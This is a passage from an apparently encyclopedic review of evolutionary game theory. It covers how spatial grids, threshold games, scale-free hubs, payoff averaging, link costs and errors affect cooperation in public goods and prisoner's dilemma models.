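| Shape factor w | r | Share of cooperators on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | About a third |
| 0.5 | 15.8 | About half |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | Nearly all, with patches of defectors |

With w = 0, only the first contribution has any value, so the game is a volunteer's dilemma. Cooperators formed thin threads instead of compact blocks, and groups with very many or very few cooperators were rarer than chance would produce, which is the opposite of assortment. Cooperators in a snowdrift game do best when they are few and scattered, but copying places each new cooperator beside the one it copied, where the two duplicate each other's work.

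When w = 0.8, a second or third contribution still adds a worthwhile benefit, so cooperators gain from clustering. When w = 0.5, cooperators met each other more often than they would have at random, but their share hardly changed. More assortment doesn't always increase cooperation, because its value depends on how much an additional cooperator adds to a group.

The update rule again makes a large difference. Under birth-death and death-birth updating, the grid raised the share of cooperators in all three games. Space harmed cooperation over a large range of parameters under pairwise comparison, but over almost none under death-birth.

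Within the strict dilemma, some cooperators survived on the grid under every update rule. With w = 0.9 and r = 4.35, about a third of players cooperated under pairwise comparison, 18 per cent under birth-death and 90 per cent under death-birth. In the linear game, cooperators needed r above roughly 2.5, half the value at which the dilemma ends.

That is far below the 4.526 that Szabó and Hauert found for groups of five on a square lattice. The models differ in the number of neighbours, in how groups form and in whether players ever copy someone who earns less, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

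Space helped most clearly in stag hunts. Under all three rules, full cooperation needed a much smaller starting share of cooperators on the grid than in random groups, because a local cluster can reach the necessary share long before the whole population does.

### Threshold games on networks

If a public good requires more than one cooperator but not the whole group, a population whose groups form at random can settle at either full defection or a mix of cooperators and defectors, depending on whether the initial share of cooperators is below or above a tipping point.

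Mikkelsen and Bach (2016), in *Threshold Games and Cooperation on Multiplayer Graphs*, simulated such games with 300 players, each with its own probability of cooperating. Every player hosted a group of itself and its neighbours. After each round, players compared the average payoffs of the cooperators and defectors they had met, and shifted their probability towards the strategy that earned more. Starting probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half the players cooperated in the first round. The networks were random regular networks, rings with and without long-distance links, and artificial social networks with high clustering.

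Most of these networks reduced cooperation compared with random groups. In random groups of seven that need two cooperators, the benefit has to be at least about 2.5 times the cost for a mixture of cooperators and defectors to exist. On the networks, cooperation collapsed at benefits higher than that. The more local the links, the higher the benefit at which it collapsed, so rings without long-distance links did worst.

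Mikkelsen and Bach trace this to chance. In the mixed state, the number of cooperators in a group varies from round to round, and a run of failed groups can push the players below the tipping point. The population can't recover from full defection, because nobody ever cooperates by accident. Players on a clustered network keep meeting the same few people, so chance affects them much as it would a small population. To test this idea, they looked for the size of well-mixed population that would collapse at the same point as each network. A simple estimate based on the number of neighbours, the number of neighbours' neighbours and the clustering predicted this size fairly well, with a correlation of 0.7.

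The same mechanism makes large groups with a low threshold fragile. When the threshold is two cooperators, each member of a larger group cooperates less often, and the chance that fewer than two cooperate rises. Mikkelsen and Bach compare this to the bystander effect, in which more witnesses to an emergency can mean less help. Their analysis predicted no such breakdown when the threshold grew in proportion to the group.

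These findings differ from Peña and colleagues' result that networks favour cooperation in every game where payoffs rise with the number of cooperators, but that result assumes death-birth updating, a network without loops and a lone mutant. In Mikkelsen and Bach's model, players compare cooperators with defectors from largely the same groups, so cooperators' contributions go to the defectors they are compared with, as under pairwise comparison. Their players also begin well above the tipping point, where random groups already do well and a network can mainly do harm. The simulations didn't test whether a network could help a few cooperators reach the tipping point, which is where Hauert's grid helped stag hunters most.

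## Hubs: networks in which some players have many more neighbours

On a regular network under pairwise comparison, weak selection never favours cooperation in a linear dilemma. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported that cooperators thrive under a very similar rule once a few players have far more neighbours than the rest. Each player played a two-person game with every neighbour and added up the payoffs (see *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules*). A player with a hundred neighbours could therefore earn far more than a player with two, and its strategy spread to more players.

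### Simulations with two-person games

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (2006), set R = 1 and P = 0 and varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1. When T is above 1, the game is a snowdrift game if S is positive and a prisoner's dilemma if S is negative. The 2005 prisoner's dilemma simulations kept S at 0, the border between the two games.

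Each population had 10,000 players with four neighbours on average, and a random half of the players began as cooperators. The scale-free networks were grown by the Barabási–Albert method, with each new player linking to two existing ones. In a network of this size, about half the players have only two neighbours, while the largest hub has around 200.

In every round, each player played every neighbour once, then compared payoffs with one random neighbour. A player who had earned less copied that neighbour's strategy with a probability equal to the gap between their payoffs divided by the largest gap possible, given how many neighbours the two had. After 10,000 rounds, Santos and colleagues averaged the share of cooperators over another 1,000 rounds, and repeated this 100 times for each pair of T and S.

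| Network | Snowdrift games (T above 1, S above 0) | Prisoner's dilemmas (T above 1, S below 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody linked to everybody | Cooperators and defectors coexist | Cooperators die out |
| Numbers of neighbours vary a little | Defectors prevail only at high temptation | Cooperators survive in part of the range |
| Scale-free, links shuffled at random | Cooperators dominate at every T | Cooperators survive in a larger part |
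| Scale-free, as grown | Defectors disappear at every T | Cooperators survive at still lower values of S |

Each player has the same number of neighbours in both scale-free networks, and only the pattern of links differs. In a grown network, the oldest players become the largest hubs and tend to be linked to each other. Shuffling the links removes many of these ties, and cooperators then do worse.

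### When two hubs meet

A small example shows why ties between hubs matter. Two neighbouring hubs each have 20 leaves, players whose only neighbour is that hub. One hub cooperates, the other defects, and half of each hub's leaves cooperate. A cooperator earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour, a defector earns 1.5, and all other payoffs are 0.

The defecting hub meets eleven cooperators (ten leaves and the other hub) and earns 16.5, while the cooperating hub earns 10 from its ten cooperating leaves. Defection is the better choice for both hubs.

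But each leaf can copy only its own hub, and both hubs earn far more than any leaf. In the first round, under the rule of Santos and colleagues, a defecting leaf beside the cooperating hub earns 1.5 and has a 27 per cent chance of switching, while a cooperating leaf beside the defecting hub earns nothing and has a 52 per cent chance. After that round, the cooperating hub has on average nearly 13 cooperating leaves and earns 12.7, while the defecting hub has about five left and earns 8.6.

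Once all the leaves have copied their own hub, the cooperating hub earns 20 and the defecting hub earns 1.5, all of it from the other hub. The defecting hub looks at the cooperating hub in one round out of 21 and then copies it with a probability of 59 per cent, so it switches to cooperation after about 36 rounds on average. Its leaves then follow. The cooperating hub was at risk at the very start, when the defecting hub was earning more, but its chance of looking at the defecting hub and copying it in that first round was only 1 per cent.

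When neighbours copy a successful player, its income falls if it is a defector and rises if it is a cooperator. The same thing happens on a regular network, but there a defector earns about as much as the cooperators around it, and they copy it before its income collapses.

The example also explains why Santos and colleagues found that a negative S threatens cooperation more than a high temptation does. Raising T from 1.5 to 2 increases the defecting hub's first income to 22, but the cooperating hub still earns 10 against the 2 of its defecting leaves, so those leaves still copy it. A negative S lowers the cooperating hub's income on each of its eleven links to defectors. With T at 1.5, if S is below about −0.77, the hub earns less than its defecting leaves, and they no longer have a reason to copy it.

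### Group games and two ways of paying

In 2008 the same line of research moved to public goods games with hosted groups, where a hub with 21 neighbours plays in 22 groups and a leaf plays in two. The simulations compared two contribution rules. Under the first, a cooperator contributes 1 to each of its groups. Under the second, it contributes 1 in total, split equally among its groups, so the hub puts 1/22 into each group and the leaf 1/2. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos, 2009) summarises this work as showing that cooperation does much better when contributions differ between players.

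Splitting the cost doesn't change which choice gives a player the higher payoff, because it divides the player's total contribution and its return on that contribution by the same number. With full or split costs, the hubs in the example gain by contributing only if r is above 2.18, and the leaves only if r is above 3.67. Both versions are therefore dilemmas for every player when r = 1.5. The table gives the hubs' payoffs at that value.

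| Payoffs at r = 1.5 | Full cost: cooperating hub | Full cost: defecting hub | Split cost: cooperating hub | Split cost: defecting hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the leaves on each side cooperate | 2 | 9 | 4.12 | 4.44 |
| All leaves have copied their own hub | 9.5 | 1.5 | 7.87 | 0.69 |

With full costs, the cooperating hub starts at a large disadvantage because it contributes 22. Its defecting leaves earn 1.5 and still copy it, but only narrowly, because the hub earns more than they do only if r is above 1.47. Once its leaves cooperate, it earns more than the defecting hub only if r is above 1.1. With split costs, it meets both conditions at any r above 1. In this small network, hubs can therefore sustain cooperation in the dilemma from r = 1.47 to 2.18 with full costs, and down to r = 1 with split costs.

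A drawback of splitting costs is that the contributions of the many small players flow to the hubs. With r = 1.5 and everybody cooperating, a leaf earns 1 and a hub 11 under full costs, compared with 0.10 and 8.56 under split costs. If r is below 1.37 under split costs, the leaves would be better off if everybody defected, so the game no longer meets the second condition for an N-person prisoner's dilemma, that everybody gains if all cooperate. Part of the apparent success of cooperation at very low r is a transfer from leaves to hubs.

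The 2009 study tested both schemes on the two-person public goods game, which is a dilemma for r between 1 and 2. It used 1,000 players with four neighbours on average, pairwise comparison with strong selection, and half cooperators at the start. With full costs, cooperators died out on regular networks at every r between 1 and 2, reached intermediate levels on networks that grew without any preference for well-connected players, and could dominate on scale-free networks. Splitting the costs changed nothing on regular networks, where every player divides by the same number, but it sharply raised the share of cooperators on scale-free networks.

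The reason is visible in the contest between two linked hubs. Suppose the cooperating hub has k neighbours and the leaves on both sides have l links each. With full costs, it earns more than the defecting hub if it has more than

k(2/r − 1) + 1

cooperating leaves in excess of its rival's. With split costs, the required excess is only

l(2/r − 1 + 1/k).

As a hub gets larger, the number of extra cooperating leaves it needs compared with its rival rises under full costs and falls under split costs. At r = 1.8, a hub with 100 neighbours, whose leaves have four links each, needs 13 more cooperating leaves than its rival under full costs but only one more under split costs.

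Cooperation also lasts in denser networks if players split the cost. Pacheco and colleagues found that on scale-free networks at r = 1.8, cooperation could hardly survive with more than ten neighbours per player under full costs, but persisted with roughly four times as many when the cost was split. They think this matters because real social networks are often dense. Splitting the cost is realistic for a player with a fixed amount of time or money to give, but much less so for one whose every favour costs the same.

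### A dilemma for each player, a coordination problem for the population

Hubs help whichever strategy they have, so the result depends on where the population starts. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) measured this dependence in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*. For every possible number of cooperators, they subtracted the probability that the next change would remove a cooperator from the probability that it would add one, then averaged the difference over 20 million runs on 1,000 networks. If the average is positive, cooperators tend to increase from that number.

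The individual game was always a prisoner's dilemma with T = B and S = 1 − B, so B = 1.25 corresponds to a benefit of five times the cost. In a well-mixed population, the average is negative at every number of cooperators. On a random regular network, it is negative when cooperators are very rare, positive when there are more of them, and negative again when they are common. The population therefore spends most of its time at a mixture of cooperators and defectors, as in a snowdrift game. On scale-free networks, the average is negative up to a tipping point and positive beyond it, as in a stag hunt. Isolated cooperators have difficulty taking over a hub, but once enough of them have, cooperation spreads to almost everybody.

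This describes how the population moves, but every player would still earn more by defecting. The tipping point also moves. At the start, when cooperators are scattered at random, the average is negative nearly everywhere. As copies settle beside their originals, the tipping point falls. Pinheiro and colleagues show two runs at B = 1.25 that both began with half cooperators. In one, enough cooperators were left when the tipping point fell, and they took over. In the other, too many had already switched, and defectors took over.

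With split costs, the tipping point falls almost to zero. In networks of 500 players, Pacheco and colleagues put it below 0.4 per cent cooperators (two players) at r = 1.5 and below 0.6 per cent (three players) at r = 1.25. However, they had placed every cooperator next to at least one other, so an isolated cooperator would do worse than theirs did.

If hubs decide the outcome, larger hubs should make it depend more on chance. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, tested this on networks of 1,000 players, gradually varying how unequal the players' numbers of neighbours were. Each newcomer made two links, with a preference for older players that ranged from none to strong. Players added up their payoffs and updated their strategies by pairwise comparison.

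Cooperators needed a minimum level of inequality in the number of neighbours to win at all, especially under weaker selection. The range of dilemmas in which they won reliably was widest at an intermediate level, a little more unequal than a Barabási–Albert network. At higher inequality, cooperators could still win in harsher dilemmas, but only in some runs, and the starting strategy of the best-connected players largely predicted which ones. Pinheiro and Hartmann add that cooperating hubs alone aren't enough. In the two-hub example, a cooperating hub with no cooperating leaves earns nothing, so nobody copies it.

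### A threshold for any network

These results come from simulations in which payoffs matter a great deal. Wang and Su studied weak selection, where payoffs matter very little. Their formula gives the threshold r* for the linear public goods game on any network, with every player hosting a group. They average each player's payoff over its groups instead of adding it up.

The threshold is a ratio of two averages over pairs of players who compete for a place. One measures how often the rivals have different strategies, which determines how much more the cooperator contributes. The other measures how much more of the contributions made around the cooperator goes to the cooperator than to its rival. Both follow from the meeting times of lines of descent, as on regular networks, but group sizes now differ, so the same contribution is worth more in a small group than in a large one.

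Wang and Su found that hubs had a small effect in scale-free networks of 100 players. They varied how strongly newcomers preferred to link to popular players and averaged the threshold r* over 1,000 networks at each setting. A moderate preference lowered the threshold slightly, and a strong one raised it. In their simulations of three sample networks with about four neighbours per player, cooperation did best on a small-world network, next best on a random network and worst on a very unequal scale-free network.

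They attribute the rise and fall to a combination of factors, including changes in clustering. Part of the harm probably comes from the two links that each newcomer makes. If the preference is very strong, nearly everybody links to the same two hubs. Each ordinary player then belongs to its own group of three and to two huge groups, where it shares all benefits with its rivals. Only its own group gives it an edge, worth r/3, and it contributes 3 in total, so cooperating puts it ahead only if r is above 9. The two hubs do no better, because they belong to the same small groups and a cooperating hub gives its rival as much as it gives itself.

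### The star

In a star, one hub is linked to n − 1 leaves, which have no other neighbours. Wang and Su find r* = 4 in a large star under each of their update rules. Under death-birth updating, r* = 4 in a star of any size.

When a leaf's place becomes vacant, the newcomer always copies the hub, its only neighbour. When the hub's place becomes vacant, the leaves compete for it, so only the leaves' payoffs matter. Each leaf belongs to two groups, the pair it hosts and the large group around the hub. All leaves get the same share of the large group's pot and the same benefit from the hub's contributions to the pairs, so neither affects the comparison between leaves. A cooperating leaf contributes 2 in total and gets back r/2 from its own contribution to its pair, which no other leaf receives. It therefore does better than a defecting leaf if r/2 > 2, or r > 4.

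The average over two groups halves every leaf's payoff alike, so it doesn't affect the threshold. A self-interested leaf would make almost the same calculation. By contributing, it gets back r/2 from its pair and r/n from the large group, at a cost of 2. It gains if

r > 4n/(n + 2).

A leaf gains from its own contributions once r exceeds 3.33 in a star of ten players, or 3.92 in a star of 100. Before r reaches 4, the only reason evolution doesn't yet favour these contributions is that each of the leaf's rivals also receives r/n from them. The hub stops facing a dilemma at a much lower r, about 2, because most of its groups are pairs. So when r is high enough for cooperation to start to win on a star, no player would do better by defecting.

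Wang and Su accept that a game may no longer be a social dilemma when r exceeds the group size. They argue that the network still matters, because cooperation doesn't win on a fully connected network even at such values. That is true, but it shows that imitation can prevent people from finding a choice that raises their own payoff, which is a different problem from sustaining a choice that lowers it.

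Cooperation does win while the game is still a dilemma when the hubs of several stars are linked. The table gives Wang and Su's thresholds for very many leaves per hub, next to the values of r at which hubs and leaves stop facing a dilemma. In a "ceiling fan", each leaf is a neighbour of one other leaf as well as of the hub.

| Network | Hub's dilemma ends at r = | Leaf's dilemma ends at r = | r* under pairwise comparison | r* under death-birth |
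|---|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two stars with linked hubs | 2 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.82 |
| Very many stars, all hubs linked | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Ceiling fan | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 3.38 |

Under death-birth updating, two linked stars are enough to bring the threshold below 2, where every player still faces a dilemma. Roughly, leaves keep copying their own hub, so each star tends towards a single strategy, and cooperation can then spread from star to star. A contest among the leaves of one star favours cooperation only above r = 4. A contest between a cooperating star and a defecting one favours it at any r above 1, because the cooperating star earns something and the defecting one almost nothing. The threshold lies between these two values. If players add up their payoffs instead of averaging them, the threshold falls to 1, so cooperation wins at every r for which there is a dilemma.

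Under pairwise comparison, the threshold for two stars is 2.67. At that value the leaves still face a dilemma, but the hubs would cooperate out of self-interest. In the ceiling fan, the triangles help cooperation under death-birth but hurt it under pairwise comparison, where the threshold is 5.25, a value at which no player faces a dilemma any more.

### Four real networks

Wang and Su also computed thresholds for four observed networks: 16 allied and rival tribes in the highlands of New Guinea, 29 Australian schoolchildren linked by whom they would like to work with, 69 groups of organisms in the Everglades food web, and 17 barn swallows linked by body contact. Across three update rules and both ways of counting payoffs, r* was between 1.37 and 2.33 times the average number of neighbours. They conclude that public goods games are a promising setting for real-world cooperation, but that networks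 alone can't fully explain it.

To find out whether these are still dilemmas, one can again sum r/n − 1 over each player's groups. A group of n adds r − n to the total for all players, and there are as many groups as players, so a player's gain from contributing is on average

r − (average number of neighbours + 1).

The game can be a strict dilemma for everybody only if this is negative. The tribes have 7.25 neighbours on average, so r must be below 8.25, but the computed thresholds run from about 13.3 to 16.9. At the lower end, the average tribe would already gain about 5 in total by contributing. At the upper end, r is greater than the number of tribes, so a contribution to any possible group returns more to the contributor than it put in. The same conclusion holds for the other three networks. Even if r* is only 1.37 times the average number of neighbours, it is above the limit whenever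 that average exceeds 2.7, as it does in all four networks.

None of these thresholds therefore shows that a network can sustain cooperation when contributing is against every player's interest. Some players may still lose by contributing, mainly those with few neighbours who belong to hubs' large groups, while the hubs gain.

This also weakens Wang and Su's comparison with two-person games. In their two-person game, a cooperator bears a cost and only the other player benefits, so the game remains a dilemma however large the benefit is. On the real networks, cooperation in this game either never wins or needs a benefit-to-cost ratio at least 8.9 times the average number of neighbours. In the public goods game, a high r removes the dilemma, which makes it easier for cooperation to win.

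Their survey of all 12,111 connected networks with three to eight players has the same weakness. Under each update rule, about 99 per cent of these networks had a threshold for cooperation in the public goods game between 0 and 30. But no group in them has more than eight members, so for any r above 8 contributing is in every player's own interest.

### Why the simulations and the weak-selection theory disagree

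Hubs helped cooperation a great deal in the simulations of 2005 to 2008, but in the theory of 2026 they help slightly or do harm. The simulations and the theory differ in several ways, all of which affect how much influence a hub has.

One is the strength of selection. In the two-hub example, a defecting leaf earns 1.5 and the cooperating hub beside it earns 10. In the simulations of Santos and colleagues, the hub never copies the poorer leaf. Under pairwise comparison with s = 0.01, as in many of Wang and Su's simulations, it copies the leaf with probability 48 per cent. Because a hub has many neighbours, it soon adopts the strategy of one of them. When the defecting hub earns 1.5 and the cooperating hub earns 20, the defecting hub copies the cooperating one with probability 55 per cent, compared with near certainty under strong selection. A hub rarely keeps its strategy long enough for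 its leaves to adopt it and raise the hub's payoff.

Averaging payoffs instead of adding them up takes away most of the hub's lead, because 20 good games then count no more than one. Linked stars with added-up payoffs have a threshold of 1, so weak selection alone doesn't rule out a strong hub effect, at least under death-birth updating.

Finally, the two kinds of study start with different numbers of cooperators and measure different things. Wang and Su start with one cooperator at a random position and test whether its chance of taking over is greater than 1/Z. Most players in a scale-free network have few neighbours, so this cooperator usually starts far from a hub. The simulations start with half the players cooperating, so about half the hubs cooperate from the start and most of them have cooperating neighbours. If a network has a tipping point, Wang and Su's test starts below it and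 the simulations often start above it. The same network can therefore do well in one test and badly in the other without either result being wrong.

### Curved payoffs on scale-free hypergraphs

Hubs also change games with curved payoffs. Llabrés and colleagues simulated 2,400 players on hypergraphs in which players belonged on average to six pairs and two trios. The shape factor was 0.5 in pairs, which made the game a snowdrift game, and 1.5 in trios, which made it closer to a stag hunt. Players added up their payoffs across their groups and used pairwise comparison with a random member of a random group.

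When every player belonged to the same number of pairs and trios, the hypergraph behaved almost exactly like a well-mixed population, as expected under this update rule. Cooperators appeared at about r = 2.18 and took over completely at about 2.67. On scale-free hypergraphs, in which the numbers of pairs and trios per player follow power laws, cooperation appeared at a lower r. The population could also settle in several states at the same r. In some cases, two mixtures of cooperators and defectors were stable, along with full defection or full cooperation.

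Llabrés and colleagues attribute this to the hubs, which become surrounded by players who use the same strategy as the hub. The share of cooperators a player meets then depends on which hub is nearby, and the population's overall share no longer predicts what happens next. Llabrés and colleagues identified the mixtures from runs that had not yet reached full cooperation or full defection.

Whether the network helped or harmed cooperation depended on which players cooperated first. Five per cent of the players started as cooperators, either the best-connected or the least-connected. Cooperators who started on the hubs took over at a much lower r than in a well-mixed population, while those who started on the leaves needed a higher r.

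A player can also be a hub in pairs but not in trios. Llabrés and colleagues varied how much the two kinds of hub overlapped, started cooperators on the hubs, and recorded the lowest r at which a state with more than 80 per cent cooperators existed. This value fell when the same players were hubs in both, and it fell further in more unequal hypergraphs. When players who were well connected in pairs were poorly connected in trios, the value hardly changed with the size of the mismatch. It was still lower than on the regular hypergraph in every case.

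A lower threshold for cooperation doesn't guarantee that the game is still a strict dilemma at that threshold. With these payoffs, a player with six pairs and two trios does better by defecting, whatever the others do, only if r is below 1.78. The condition is strictest when its partners in the pairs defect and its partners in the trios cooperate, because a contribution is then worth most. Between 1.78 and 2.18, such a player loses by cooperating among defectors but gains in some other surroundings. Cooperation that first appears in that interval thrives in a mixture of snowdrift games and stag hunts, where the hubs help the population past a tipping point. The hubs would be sustaining cooperation in a strict dilemma only if it appeared below 1.78.

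## How the hub effect depends on counting payoffs, costs and errors

The simulations in which hubs sustain cooperation share an argument with four premises:

- A player's payoff is the total over all its games.
- A game pays nothing at worst, or costs its players very little.
- Players copy neighbours with higher totals.
- Players hardly ever change strategy for any other reason.

If all four premises hold, neighbours copy a hub whichever strategy it has, which lowers a defecting hub's payoff and raises a cooperating hub's. But each premise can fail while the game remains the same dilemma. Applying the argument to real societies also requires assuming that some people have far more contacts than others.

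### Totals or averages

If everyone has the same number of neighbours, dividing each player's total payoff by the number of games they play changes only the strength of selection, but on a network with hubs it also changes how players rank by payoff.

In the earlier example of two linked hubs with 20 leaves each and a temptation of 1.5, the cooperating hub starts by earning 10 in total but only 0.48 per game, and its average could never exceed 1. A defecting leaf beside it plays one game and earns 1.5, so if players compare averages, this leaf never copies the hub. But the hub can copy the leaf, and has a 33 per cent chance of switching to defection in the first round, compared with 1 per cent when players compare totals. Since no defecting leaf ever changes its strategy, cooperation eventually dies out.

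Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, studied the range between the two ways of counting. A player with k neighbours and a total of P had the payoff

αP + (1 − α)P/k,

so α = 1 gives totals and α = 0 gives averages. They used scale-free networks of 5,000 to 50,000 players with four neighbours on average, and the same payoffs as in the two-hub example, with a temptation between 1 and 2. With totals, cooperators dominated over the whole range. Their share fell steadily as α fell, and with pure averages they almost disappeared at any temptation above 1.2, much as they do on regular networks.

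At a temptation of 1.5, most of the largest hubs cooperated until α was very close to 0, although most players with few neighbours had already turned to defection at higher values of α. The two-hub example suggests a reason, since the cooperating hub starts out ahead of its defecting leaves whenever α is above 0.11. Strategies passed mainly from hubs to players with fewer neighbours at every α above 0, and in the opposite direction only with pure averages. But when α was small, hubs also switched strategy much more often, and Szolnoki, Perc and Danku think this is why cooperation could no longer spread from them.

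Averaging also makes payoff differences smaller, which weakens selection even if the strength parameter s stays the same, as *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) points out. Once all the leaves have copied their own hub, the cooperating hub has a total payoff of 20 and the defecting hub 1.5, while their averages are 0.95 and 0.07. Under pairwise comparison with s = 1, the defecting hub copies the cooperating one almost certainly if they compare totals, but with a probability of only 71 per cent if they compare averages. A simulation that changes the way of counting and keeps s fixed therefore also changes how strong selection is.

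Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, found that averaging payoffs can remove the advantage of unequal networks altogether. They also found that unequal networks support more cooperation than regular ones when players interact rarely, but nearly the same amount when players interact often.

The hub starts with a smaller lead in group games. In the public goods version of the two-hub example, with full costs and r = 1.5, the cooperating hub has a total payoff of 2 and the defecting leaf has 1.5, but the leaf has the higher average payoff, 0.75 compared with 0.09.

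Cooperation can survive when players compare average payoffs, if they can change partners. In *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, Yoshino and Masuda (2010) simulated 100 players whose links formed and broke over time. Links between a cooperator and a defector broke eight times as fast as links between two cooperators. Cooperation survived under every update rule they tried except birth-death, provided that links changed quickly compared with strategies and enough players cooperated at the start. Cooperators do well here because they lose defecting partners sooner, a form of assortment that doesn't require hubs.

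### A cost for every link

Keeping up a relationship takes time or money. Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, subtracted a fixed cost h from both players' payoffs in every game. A player still gains exactly as much by defecting as before. In the two-hub example, the starting payoffs become:

| Cost per link (h) | Cooperating hub | Defecting leaf beside it | Defecting hub | Cooperating leaf beside it |
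|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.5 | 16.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4.75 | 1.25 | 11.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 6 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −11 | 0.5 | −4.5 | −1 |

The cooperating hub pays the cost 21 times and its leaf pays it once, so the hub's lead disappears when h reaches 0.425. At h = 0.5, the cooperating hub earns less than its defecting leaves, but the defecting hub still earns more than its cooperating leaves. A moderate cost therefore removes the influence of cooperating hubs before that of defecting hubs. The lead is much smaller in the public goods version. The hub is in 20 more groups than the leaf and leads by only 0.5, so a fee of 0.025 per group, a fortieth of a contribution, cancels its lead.

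Masuda simulated 5,000 players with eight neighbours on average, half of whom cooperated at the start. The cost made no difference on a random regular network. On a scale-free network, hubs helped cooperation as before if the cost was below about 0.24. Above that value, players with more neighbours earned less, and strategies spread from players with few neighbours to the hubs. With a cost of 0.3, the scale-free network had more cooperators than the regular one only for temptations up to 1.4. With a cost of 0.6, the limit was 1.1, and with a cost of 1, the scale-free network no longer had more cooperators at any temptation.

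When the cost was above about 2, roughly half of the players on the scale-free network still cooperated after 5,000 rounds, whatever the temptation. Players with few neighbours lost the least, so they had little reason to copy anybody and could keep their starting strategies for more than 300,000 rounds. The level of cooperation therefore doesn't show that cooperating was successful.

Masuda suggests that high costs may be typical of environmental problems and political conflicts, where people can't opt out and the best available outcome is the least bad one. These are standard examples of N-person dilemmas, so high costs there would be a serious problem for the hub effect. That argument depends on people having no alternative, however. According to *Evolution of cooperation in costly institutions*, a participation cost can help cooperation if there is also a free institution, because defectors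 mostly join the free one and the cooperators in the costly one mostly interact with each other.

### Why adding a constant matters

Subtracting h from every payoff, like adding any constant, has no effect in a well-mixed population. Everybody there plays the same number of games, so their totals change by the same amount, and copying depends only on differences. On a network, a player with k neighbours gets the constant k times. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009) show in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* that adding d to every payoff changes the gap between two players' totals by d times the difference in their numbers of neighbours. For example, adding 1 per game puts a hub with 21 neighbours 20 points further ahead of a leaf, which has one neighbour.

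Two payoff tables can describe the same dilemma, with the same gain from switching strategy in every situation, and still produce different outcomes on the same network. Most simulations set the payoff for mutual defection to 0. This convention is harmless in a well-mixed population, but on a network with hubs it becomes a substantive assumption that two defectors are no better or worse off than if they had never met.

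Luthi and colleagues tested the hub effect in snowdrift games with 4,900 players and four neighbours on average. When they subtracted 1 from every payoff, scale-free networks seemed to have less cooperation than square lattices. When they added 1, scale-free networks did no better than random ones, and the results varied greatly from run to run. A likely reason for the variation is that the bonus lets defecting hubs keep high payoffs even when their neighbours also defect. With 1 extra per game, a defector with 21 defecting neighbours earns 21, while a cooperator with ten cooperating neighbours earns 20. Without the bonus, the defector would earn 0 and the cooperator 10. With the bonus, the outcome therefore depends more on which strategies the largest hubs start with. Masuda, however, found that hubs still helped cooperation when players received a bonus for each game.

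To remove this dependence, Luthi and colleagues subtract from each game's payoff the amount a player could guarantee itself by playing safe, then add up the results. This amount is P in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, where defecting guarantees it, and S in the snowdrift game, where cooperating does. A constant added to every payoff raises the guaranteed amount equally, so it cancels out. Hubs can still earn much more than other players, but they can also lose much more. In the prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks, this scheme led to less cooperation than plain totals but more than averages.

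The correction changes nothing in the two-hub example, where the guaranteed payoff is 0. It also leaves the hub effect unchanged in the original prisoner's dilemma simulations, which set P to 0.

The correction does not resolve the problem Masuda raised, though. A cost per link also lowers the guaranteed payoff, so the scheme cancels the cost and players behave as if relationships cost nothing. That is reasonable if h only reflects a modeller's choice of scale. If every relationship really has a cost, a hub with many unprofitable relationships has a low payoff, and the scheme leaves this out.

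### Errors

On a scale-free network, a mistake by a hub does far more damage than a mistake by a leaf. Suppose everybody cooperates in the two-hub example and a leaf defects by mistake. The leaf earns 1.5 while its hub earns 20. Under the copying rule of Santos and colleagues, the leaf cooperates again after about two rounds on average. If a hub defects by mistake, it earns 31.5 and its leaves earn nothing, so all 20 leaves copy it in the next round. The hub's payoff falls to 1.5, but the hub takes another 36 rounds on average to copy the other hub and cooperate again.

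Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2017), in *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks*, simulated such errors in populations of about 1,000 players with four neighbours on average. After each update, the player switched to the opposite strategy with a small probability. The researchers also predicted the outcomes with the method of Pinheiro and colleagues. In the simulations, players added up their payoffs. The table shows the share of cooperators in the simulations, not the predictions.

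| Network | No errors | Error rate of 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Random regular | 58% | 41% |
| Square lattice | 55% | 28% |
| Scale-free, 80 per cent cooperate at the start | 97% | 47.5% |
| Scale-free, 20 per cent cooperate at the start | 19% | 47.5% |

Without errors, the scale-free network has a tipping point. The 19 per cent is an average over 500 runs, of which 93 ended in full cooperation and 407 in full defection. With errors, the tipping point disappears, and the population reaches the same mixture of cooperators and defectors from both starting points. Ichinose and colleagues conclude that scale-free networks are the most vulnerable to errors, because a few cooperating hubs sustain cooperation and are hard to return to cooperation once they defect.

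The evidence for this ranking is weaker than the table suggests. The regular networks had a temptation of only 1.005 and strong selection, while the scale-free network had a temptation of 1.25 and selection a hundred times weaker, so errors had more influence there relative to payoffs. Errors alone would lead to 50 per cent cooperators on any network. The scale-free network ended up close to that figure, so errors raised the share of cooperators in the runs that started low. The prediction method was also unreliable for scale-free networks. It predicted 14 per cent cooperators in the mixture because it ignores whether the cooperators are on the hubs. The study does establish that near-certain full cooperation on a scale-free network can depend on players almost never making mistakes.

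### Who pays and who benefits

A hub's total also depends on how cooperators' costs and benefits grow with their number of neighbours. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, compare three kinds of good, none of which benefits the giver:

- The cooperator pays c for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives b.
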